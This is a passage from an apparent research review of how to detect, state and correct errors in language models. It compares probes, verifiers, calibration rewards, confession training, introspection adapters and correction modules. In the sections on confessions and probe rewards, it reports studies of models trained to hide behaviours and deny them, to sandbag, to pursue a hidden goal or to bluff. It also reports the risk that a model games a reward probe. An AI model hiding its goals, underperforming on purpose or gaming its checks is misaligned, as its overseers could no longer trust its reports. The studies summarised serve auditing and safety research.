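Li and Zhu picked the best rule for each cell after seeing the results, which favours the rules. Even so, the verifier's median lead of half a point is small, given that it needs labelled solutions from each model.

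The HSRM evaluation omits majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. This omission is serious because voting is hard to beat. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting over eight solutions per problem averaged 66.2% across seven benchmarks. Eight other reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, all below voting.

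A verifier can also weight the votes in majority voting. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) does this with a small verifier, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 70.0% to 72.7% with only two solutions, where a plain vote cannot settle a disagreement. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) scores the candidates jointly, which improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over other methods.

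HSRM gained little from checking more candidates. Going from 8 to 64 on GSM8K added between 0.2 and 1.2 points. A verifier that uses little compute makes the extra checks practical, but the model still had to write the other 56 solutions.

### Comparison with fine-tuned reward models

The strongest model compared with HSRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. To label a step, they had a model continue the solution from that point eight times and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A 72-billion-parameter model then checked the steps independently, and they kept only solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the error, which was about 40% of the data in one experiment. The resulting model averaged 67.6% on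 their seven benchmarks, 1.4 points above majority voting.

HSRM nearly matches the process reward model on GSM8K with about 3,500 times fewer parameters. It trails on the harder benchmarks, most of all on AIME, though that result may have more to do with training data than with what hidden states contain. Li and Zhu had only 20 AIME problems for training, and any that the language model never solved gave no training signal. They tested on 70, so each problem changes the score by 1.4 points. When they trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench, it stayed close to the process reward model.

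The scoring may also have put the larger model at a disadvantage. Li and Zhu used its score for the last step, while Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the last step's score worked better for models trained on labels from continuations, and the product or minimum worked better for models trained on a judge's labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained with both kinds of label, so it is unclear how much the choice of score mattered.

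This comparison also changes two things at once, because the process reward model is fine-tuned and reads another model's text. It had no training on Qwen3's solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, ran a closer test by giving both kinds of verifier the same training solutions. Their adapter, SWIFT, takes the hidden states of every token from all layers and computes two numbers for each token, a reward r and a weight g between 0 and 1. The score of a solution is the weighted average:

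score = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

SWIFT has only about 270,000 parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues compared it with EurusRM-7B, a text-based reward model that they trained further with LoRA. Both were trained on eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems per dataset. SWIFT's average scores across three base models and selection from 4, 16 and 64 candidates were 57.5% on MATH, 89.0% on GSM8K and 71.7% on code comprehension, compared with 51.1%, 88.4% and 63.7% for EurusRM-7B.

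These results are better evidence for hidden states than HSRM's text comparison, since the text model here had extensive pretraining. But LoRA training raised its MATH score by only 0.1 points, from 51.0%, which suggests that the rank-4 adapter or the training recipe made poor use of the data. Guo and colleagues also trained the LoRA on a separate reader, not on the model that wrote the solutions, so their result does not conflict with the advantage Kapoor and colleagues found for LoRA over a probe.

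### Models that think before answering

Qwen3 can also write a long, separately marked passage of reasoning before its final response. Li and Zhu tested whether HSRM should read both the reasoning and the response or only the response. For Qwen3 4B on MATH-500, the within-problem AUROC was 0.672 with both and 0.884 with only the response. For the 1.7B model, it was 0.669 and 0.736.

They suggest that the model may pursue a wrong idea while thinking and correct it later, so hidden states from the middle of the trace carry little information about the final answer. Another possible explanation is that HSRM averages over all the steps, so the few informative ones in a long trace may have little effect on the average. Leaving out the trace does not remove its influence, because the hidden states of the answer can still draw on the thinking through attention.

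The better ranking raised best-of-8 accuracy only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.0% for the 4B model and from 82.0% to 83.7% for the 1.7B model. The AUROC of 0.884 may also be based on few problems, because only problems with both right and wrong attempts count towards it. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of just 100 problems and three training runs.

### Scoring each step with ReProbe

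HSRM is trained on final answers, so its training does not favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions with correct answers and found that a substantial share contained flawed steps, especially on harder problems. Best-of-N accuracy counts these solutions as successes.

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a read-only adapter with fewer than 10 million parameters to judge each reasoning step in *ReProbe*. It applies the uncertainty heads of Shelmanov and colleagues to steps instead of claims. One version reads attention and next-token probabilities, as those heads do, and another reads hidden states from all layers. The last token was the most informative in about 40% of steps, which supports Li and Zhu's decision to read the step endings.

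The training data were about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, with steps labelled by either DeepSeek-R1 or the base model itself. Ni and colleagues call the second option self-supervised, but the labelling model was given the reference solution, so the method still needs problems with known answers. They give the cost of DeepSeek's labels as about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

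The adapter was tested on mathematics, planning tasks such as arranging trips and meetings, and general and scientific questions. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B with thinking mode off. Detection is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong steps, and selection by the accuracy after choosing among ten solutions, or five for planning tasks.

| Scorer | Detection, mathematics | Detection, other tasks | Selection, mathematics | Selection, other tasks |
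|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score, or a single solution | 0.129 | 0.368 | 87.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 89.2% | 44.8% |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 89.7% | 45.8% |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 87.6% | 46.4% |
| ReProbe, attention and probabilities, DeepSeek labels | 0.441 | 0.617 | 89.0% | 47.1% |

The process reward model detects wrong steps slightly better than ReProbe in mathematics. ReProbe does clearly better outside mathematics, although it too was trained only on mathematics. The planning results are the cleanest evidence that it transfers, because Ni and colleagues used some examples from the two question-answering sets to decide which version of the adapter to keep. The version with hidden states and the model's own labels scored between 0.785 and 0.819 on the planning tasks, while the best process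 reward model on each task scored between 0.730 and 0.768.

ReProbe's lead over the process reward model shrinks when it is used to choose a solution. Outside mathematics, the gain is one to two points, and the version of ReProbe that best detects wrong steps is the worst of the three at selecting solutions. Question difficulty may again be the reason, because the detection measure pools steps from different questions.

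Step scores can also guide a solution while the model writes it. In *beam search*, the model keeps five partial solutions, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five of the 25 that score highest. The best ReProbe version averaged 76.6% over seven datasets, compared with 71.6% for the better of two process reward models. But on MATH, beam search reached between 82% and 90%, whichever scorer it used, which is below the 92.4% that Ni and colleagues report for a single ordinary solution. Unless the test problems differed, beam search lowered the model's accuracy there.

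ReProbe's advantage is less consistent when models think before answering. For Qwen3 32B, it scored 0.631 at detecting wrong steps in mathematics, far below the process reward model's 0.748, but outside mathematics it scored higher, 0.558 to 0.532. In best-of-10 selection for Qwen3 1.7B, it averaged 60.6%, the same as choosing the solution with the highest probability, while the best process reward model reached 63.0%. Ni and colleagues cut off the thinking in the training data after 1,024 tokens, so the adapter was not trained on the later parts of long traces.

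ReProbe saves less time than one would expect from the parameter counts. It scored 500 MATH solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Neither figure includes the time spent generating the solutions.

Combining the two kinds of verifier can also improve detection. Ni and colleagues used logistic regression to combine ReProbe's score with that of another process reward model. On MATH, this raised step detection to 0.613, from 0.529 for that version of ReProbe alone and 0.586 for the process reward model alone. The hidden states may contain information that the larger model cannot recover from the text. But combining two text-based verifiers that make different mistakes could also improve detection, and Ni and colleagues did not test such a pair.

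## Training the model to state its confidence or report its faults

Users with only text access to a language model can't run any of the adapters described so far, which all need its internal activations. They need a confidence estimate in the reply itself, and researchers can train a model to write one. This is where fine-tuning is most likely to outperform a frozen probe, because the model can reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, and the same weights produce both the answer and the estimate.

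### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With the usual score, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and changed the reward to

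reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

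If the model states confidence q and its true chance of being correct is p, its average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

A reward for calibration alone lacks this second property. With only the squared penalty, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, that answer still scores 0, but an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, given with 70% confidence, averages 0.49. A logarithmic loss could not replace the squared penalty, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

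### RLCR against a probe and a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

The comparison with a frozen model is direct. They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with the ordinary reward, then fitted a linear probe to that model's last-layer hidden states and fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge its answers. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the calibration error:

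| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Other tasks, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Other tasks, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the ordinarily trained model | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| Separate fine-tuned classifier | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
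| Stated by the RLCR model | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

RLCR outperformed the probe in every reported comparison and lowered accuracy only slightly on the training tasks, from 63.0% to 62.1% on HotpotQA and from 72.9% to 72.7% in mathematics. It also generalized to new tasks better than the classifier did and required running half as many large models.

RLCR's advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones is less certain. In mathematics, it did only slightly better than the probe and much worse than the classifier. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a higher AUROC than RLCR, at 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics by first training the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version's accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%,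 compared with 52.5% for the ordinarily trained model.

The probe was also a fairly weak baseline. It was linear and read the last layer, where Stacey and colleagues found that probes transfer worst. A probe on a middle layer might have narrowed the gap.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis of uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The ordinarily trained model had an error of 0.34 even when prompted to write such an analysis.

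### Why stated confidence stays high

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers a model produces, so a model that nearly always writes 0.95 will seldom be rewarded for writing 0.3, even when 0.3 would earn more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before such training, three current models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that they gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

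There is also a proven limit on how quickly the model can learn. The training signal for each possible number is proportional to how often the model already picks it. If one number has probability 1 − ε, the signals for all the numbers add up to at most 2ε. For a model that writes 0.95 in 98% of cases, the total is at most 0.04.

Their retest of RLCR on Qwen3 8B confirms the gain and shows this limit. Over eight mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 34.4% to 14.5% and AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824. On eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge, calibration error fell from 46.9% to 31.2%, still very large, and AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.694. The trained model's confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement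 Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR almost never produces very low confidence, and that its good calibration on familiar problems does not carry over to new kinds of problems.

Wang and colleagues address this with a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's label, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Training uses equally many responses for each target value, and the model is trained to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses. After this training, RLCR reached a calibration error of 8.6% and an AUROC of 0.863 in mathematics, and 18.2% and 0.713 on the other benchmarks. Accuracy rose slightly on both.

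### Teaching the model to state a probe's score

A frozen probe can supply the low confidence scores missing from the model's own statements. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to read Qwen3 14B's hidden state between its reasoning and its answer. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe's average calibration error was 0.056, compared with 0.542 for the model's stated confidence.

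That model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about RLCR. The results were closer for a model built for forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the probe and the stated probability separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

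Xi and colleagues then moved the probe's scores into the model's text:

1. The model wrote 20 responses to each training question, with a stated confidence in each.
2. The probe scored every response, and its score replaced the stated number. A wrong answer that had claimed 85, for example, now claimed 66.
3. Another language model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
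4. The researchers fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint of the model, from before its chat and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

On the three new sets of questions, the fine-tuned model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.715 for the original model. Its calibration error was 0.113, about twice the probe's, so some of the signal was lost when the model expressed its confidence in text. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, no signal was lost, since the fine-tuned model's calibration error was 0.023 and the probe's was 0.030. Accuracy on the new sets rose from 25.8% to 27.9%, but it rose as much when the researchers left the original confidence numbers in place, so the probe's scores did not cause that gain.

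The probe's scores made better training targets than the model's true success rate, which is the share of its own attempts that were correct. When Xi and colleagues labelled each response with the true success rate, the error on new questions was 0.227. They suggest that the model can learn to reproduce a probe's score because the score depends only on what the hidden state contains. The true success rate also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

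The model mostly learns in this way which questions it can answer. Giving all the responses to a question the same average score reduced the calibration error further, from 0.113 to 0.099. The probe only weakly separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detected wrong answers that the original model gave consistently. On questions where the original model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average confidence was 0.67.

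ConfTuner, which trains only the final number, ranked answers to new questions better, with an AUROC of 0.815. But in 28% of the responses that stated a confidence in both the reasoning and the verdict, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% under Xi and colleagues' method. That disagreement would undo much of the benefit for a reader who sees both numbers.

### Training models to confess

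A model can also learn to say that it got something wrong. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) teaches this with 385 school-level questions generated by GPT-4.1, each with one true and one false answer. Each training example presents one of the answers as the model's own earlier reply. The user then asks whether it was true, and the model learns to answer honestly. Each question appears once with each answer, so knowing which questions are hard doesn't help the model tell true answers from false ones. But the false answers were not the model's own mistakes, so the model is learning to check a given statement, which an outside observer who knew the facts could also do.

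OpenAI's December 2025 method covers misbehaviour as well as factual mistakes. The model completes a task, then writes a separate confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault, and that the trained models seldom left misbehaviour out. A model that confessed to everything would also leave nothing out, so users also need false confessions to be rare.

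Models sometimes confess falsely even without such training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions about that habit, although nobody had trained it to invent them. It admitted to three other untrained traits about as often, while two Qwen models did so at most once in 40. Any study that measures confessions therefore needs to ask an unmodified copy of the same model the same questions.

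*Split Personality Training* trains a LoRA to produce the honest reports and keeps it off while the model writes its main answer. The other two methods train the weights that the model uses for everything.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one LoRA that makes many different fine-tuned models describe what their fine-tuning taught them. The models report lasting behaviours, such as adding errors when a user asks for spelling corrections, or playing down fire risks. The adapter does not mark a particular date or sum as wrong, so its scores can't be compared with the AUROCs of error detectors. The study is relevant because it tests whether a small amount of training can get a model to report information it already holds about itself.

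The researchers fine-tuned up to 682 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour from one of eight categories. They then attached the same LoRA to each version, asked questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and trained the LoRA to produce the correct description. In a second stage, they collected the LoRA's reports on models it had not seen and trained it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

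The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then not to admit them. An AI investigator given the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best existing tool that reads a model's internals. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses per model. On a model with 52 behaviours that all served one hidden goal, the adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the goal.

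False reports are the main weakness. Two of the test models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some evaluations. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses reported some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If 100 of 1,000 models sandbagged and an auditor took one response from each model, these rates would give 33 true reports and 142 false ones.

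### Does the adapter repeat its training descriptions?

The false reports could mean that the adapter has learned a set of descriptions and picks a likely one. Shenoy and colleagues removed some obvious clues from the training data that gave the models their behaviours. They rewrote responses that mentioned the behaviour openly, and mixed in ordinary conversations and examples where a trigger appeared without the behaviour.

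Several results suggest that the adapter does more than repeat descriptions from its training. With an adapter, Qwen3 14B correctly described 77.3% of behaviours that were absent from the adapter's training, compared with under 10% without one. This figure may be too high, because two of the training categories shared many behaviours, so the adapter's training may have included some of the "new" ones in another form. Adding a single fixed vector to the hidden states at one layer also more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The vector is the same for every model, so the specific content of a correct report must come from the fine-tuned model.

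In another test, the researchers started with a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained an adapter on fine-tuned versions of it, without teaching the adapter to report that behaviour. The adapter reported it in 8% of responses for one behaviour and 10% for another. The rate was 0% without the adapter, but that baseline does not show how often the adapter would report these behaviours in a model that lacks them. One of the two behaviours was unwarranted optimism towards certain users. The ordinary Llama in *Did you lie?* also reported having this trait on 8 of 40 questions, though those questions asked about it directly.

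Other results do suggest that the adapter repeats its training data. For the two sandbagging models, it mostly produced descriptions in the format of that data. One such description was that the model would answer questions about current events wrongly unless the user gave a password, but neither model worked that way. Adding harmless behaviours to the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, as one would expect if the adapter partly guesses from what it has seen most often. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set when a model has no behaviour to report.

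The sandbagging test had no harmless fine-tuned Llama 70B as a control. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows why such a control matters. It used a different method of extracting confessions, and a control model with no hidden behaviour still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details largely followed the wording of the question.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a later adapter that uses both the suspect model and its fine-tuning data. In the paper's tests, it detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many invented reports as the introspection adapter, which missed some behaviours and consistently named wrong ones in their place. An auditor without the fine-tuning data could not use this adapter.

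### Where in the network the training happens

The reliability of a self-report may depend on which layers hold the information. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose products for fictional characters. Each character had hidden random preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state those preferences as numbers, which it had not been trained to do. They measured how faithful the reports were by correlating them with the preferences implied by the model's choices.

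A 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could report them faithfully. At an early checkpoint, its choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83. Between the two checkpoints, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network.

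To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers used the 40-layer Qwen3 14B, which gave unfaithful reports after LoRA training on all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful than training later layers as well. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the later layers, which the model already uses to put things into words, can use information stored in the early ones. Shenoy and colleagues saw a similar pattern with small introspection adapters confined to one layer, which worked better as that layer approached the middle of the network and worse beyond it.

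This experiment concerns preferences that a model has absorbed from many consistent examples. A single wrong date leaves no such trace in the weights, so the result does not carry over directly to error detection. But it suggests an easy experiment: anyone training a LoRA to report errors could try leaving out the later layers.

### A frozen probe as the reward

Xi and colleagues used a probe to write training examples. A probe can also replace the grader in reinforcement learning, which helps where checking an answer is expensive. Prasad and colleagues used probes this way to reward corrections and retractions. They estimate that 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 with Gemini and web search as the judge, whereas the probes cost $3,818.

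During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they read the model being trained, that model could raise its reward by shifting its hidden states without writing anything better. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses the same arrangement to train a generator of practice problems, points out that using a frozen copy makes the reward depend only on the text. It also warns that even an accurate probe is useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, because training relies on differences in reward.

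The training by itself reduced inventions by only 10%. The average number of checkable claims per response barely changed, so the reduction did not come from the model saying less. In use, the probes caught 56% of the model's inventions. The model corrected 22% of these and properly retracted 36%, so about a third of all its inventions were fixed or withdrawn.

Even when the probe runs on a frozen copy, the model being trained can still learn to write text that misleads it. Prasad and colleagues, who also rewarded replies for being clear and on topic, saw no sign of this but say longer training might produce it. Their evaluation used the same Gemini grading procedure that had labelled the probes' training data, so text that misled both the grader and the probe would have been scored as an improvement. *Drop the Act* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses a probe on a frozen copy to discourage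 reasoning steps written only for show, and one of its measures of success is that probe's score. Because it targets the honesty of the written reasoning, a better score does not necessarily mean fewer wrong answers.

Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's, so a service would not have to keep both models in memory. Other kinds of training can disturb a probe more, as the coding reward did in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps to explain why. In ten runs, reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff on questions whose answers it could not derive. A probe fitted before the training still separated these from answerable questions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had all drifted upwards. Even the unanswerable questions averaged above the original cutoff,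 so the old probe would have remained usable only with a new threshold.

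## Correcting errors: a frozen-base module against LoRA

A probe can flag a wrong answer, and a fine-tuned model can flag it in its reply, but most users want the right answer. A detector only has to produce one number per answer, while a correction requires the missing fact or step, which must come from another source if the base model doesn't have it. An adapter that corrects errors also changes what the model writes, so it can make the output worse, whereas a read-only adapter leaves the output unchanged.

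### Why detection is not enough

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The researchers then added the difference between the two groups' average hidden states to the model's hidden states as it wrote. The direction of this difference also separates the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

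Galeone and colleagues got better results with directions built from the output weights of words that open cautious replies and refusals. On 30 harder questions, about things like treaties that were never signed, a mixture of two such directions raised refusals from 13% to 60%. It caused one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. They credit the mixing, which rotates the first direction 15° towards the second. But on the harder questions they compared the mixture only with no intervention, and in a smaller test the unrotated direction did almost as well, with 85% refusals against 90% for the mixture.

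A model should refuse to name the capital of an invented country. If the country is real, correcting a wrong answer requires naming the right capital, which the model may be unable to do. When Prasad and colleagues' probes flagged a fabricated claim, for example, the model retracted it more often than it corrected it.

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they could correct the same errors when they came from an external source. Words such as "But" and "However" made the models more likely to correct themselves. For these errors, a detector that prompts the model to recheck its output might be enough, but missing knowledge has to come from a search, another model or further training.

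### A module that adjusts the output scores

Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, trained a module to correct Gemma 4 E2B, which has 4.65 billion text parameters, without changing its weights. For each token, the module reads the last-layer hidden state h, a list of 1,536 numbers, and adds a correction to the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities:

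new scores = base scores + g × W_up GELU(W_down h)

W_down reduces h to 128 numbers. GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. W_up turns the result into one adjustment for each of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and g is a single learned number that scales all the adjustments. If the right token has a score of 2 and the only other likely token has a score of 4, the right token's probability is 0.12. An adjustment of 3 to the right token's score raises its probability to 0.73.

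The module has 34 million parameters, 0.73% as many as the base model, and about 99% of them are in W_up. It has no separate error detector. Because g is the same for every input, the module adds something at every token and has to learn to make the addition negligible where the base model is already right.

Training used 83,400 pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one from the base model, on 17,810 different prompts about facts, arithmetic and everyday situations. It had two stages:

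1. In 2,000 steps of supervised training, the module learned to make the correct answer more likely. The loss included 0.1 times the KL divergence from the base model's probabilities, to keep the corrected model close to the original.
2. In 500 steps of direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer the correct answer to the base model's wrong one. The loss was −log σ(0.1 × [log p(correct) − log p(wrong)]).

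The KL penalty covers only the answer tokens in the training examples, so it never compares the two models on ordinary text. The second stage has no KL penalty, and little besides a much lower learning rate limits how far the model changes. The preference loss is 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely and still 0.31 when the correct one is 22,000 times as likely, so training continues to widen the gap between their probabilities long after the model has started choosing correctly. Standard DPO measures both probabilities relative to the original model's, but Kishore's version does not.

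Training took about 25 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. Generating text takes about a second per token because the software reprocesses the whole sequence each time. This slowness seems to come from the software, since the module's formula needs only the current token's hidden state, which a model with a KV cache also computes. Kishore, however, says the module can't use a KV cache because it reads the hidden states of the full sequence.

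### Results on the exam and on other tests

The main test is a 60-question exam, with 20 questions each on arithmetic, facts and practical situations. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. A second version adds phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the same questions. The other tests are MMLU, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and eight "car-wash" questions about a person's unstated goal. Part of the table in the paper is garbled, but eulogik's *Prajna-CRNv2*, the model card from Kishore's organisation, gives the same results clearly:

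| Model | Exam (60) | Reworded (120) | MMLU (200) | BoolQ (200) | Car-wash (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Gemma | 7 (11.7%) | not measured | 125 (62.5%) | 144 (72.0%) | 6 |
| With correction module | 32 (53.3%) | 52 (43.3%) | 125 (62.5%) | 144 (72.0%) | 6 |
| With LoRA | 50 (83.3%) | 93 (77.5%) | 64 (32.0%) | 110 (55.0%) | 0 |

The module's net gain is 25 questions, or 47% of the 53 the base model got wrong. LoRA's is 43, or 81%. Kishore says the module corrects 53.3% of the base model's errors, but that figure is its exam score, which includes questions the base model could already answer. The abstract gives LoRA's losses on the other tests as 30 to 75%. In percentage points, they are 30.5 on MMLU, 17 on BoolQ and 75 on the car-wash questions.

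LoRA's lead on the exam is too large to be chance, and so is its loss on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The 75-point loss comes from only six questions. The module's identical totals are good evidence that it did no serious damage on MMLU or BoolQ, although a loss of a point or two could easily go undetected with 200 questions.

### The LoRA baseline

Kishore's description of the LoRA training lists the data, the loss on answer tokens and the preference stage, but no KL penalty. If there was none, the comparison exaggerates the cost of fine-tuning. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA detector kept its abilities once they added a strong enough KL penalty, and there is similar evidence for ordinary fine-tuning. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRAs on five writing tasks, with 1,000 examples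 each, for Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the average loss on six general benchmarks and the gain on the new task:

| KL weight | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A penalty weight of 0.01 removed over 90% of the damage and kept about 70% of the gain. Also mixing ordinary web text into the training, with a weight of 0.001, kept the full gain and reduced the damage to between 2 and 3 points. Scores on these tasks depend more on writing style than on new facts, so a penalty might remove a larger share of the corrections made by Kishore's LoRA. But the LoRA is 18 questions ahead of the module, so it could lose some corrections and still lead.

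The preference stage may also have caused much of the damage. In one experiment, Kishore moved the correction from the output scores to the hidden states at layer 7. After supervised training with the KL penalty, this version got 4 of 6 MMLU questions right. After the preference stage, it scored 13% on MMLU and gave the same answer to every BoolQ question. The LoRA went through 600 steps of the same kind of preference training, and Kishore doesn't report its scores from before that stage.

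Some of the loss may be due to answer format. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, the frozen model and the module both scored 0 out of 200 because they wrote full sentences where the scoring program required a single letter. A LoRA trained to give short factual answers could fail a multiple-choice test in a similar way, even if it retained the knowledge.

The current module is also about five times as large as the LoRA, which has 6.6 million parameters, because Kishore matched the LoRA to an earlier version of the module. This makes the LoRA's lead on the exam more impressive, but does little to explain where it did worse. The LoRA also trained for 3,000 supervised steps and the module for 2,000. Kishore notes that this favours the LoRA on correction, but it also gave the LoRA more time to drift from the original model.

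A fairer comparison would train both adapters at several KL weights and plot corrections against losses. The KL divergence might also measure the damage, but the evidence is mixed, so direct tests of other abilities are still necessary. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's divergence from its base, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found this pattern on one dataset and often the reverse on another, though with only six training runs per comparison.

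### Whether freezing the weights protects the model

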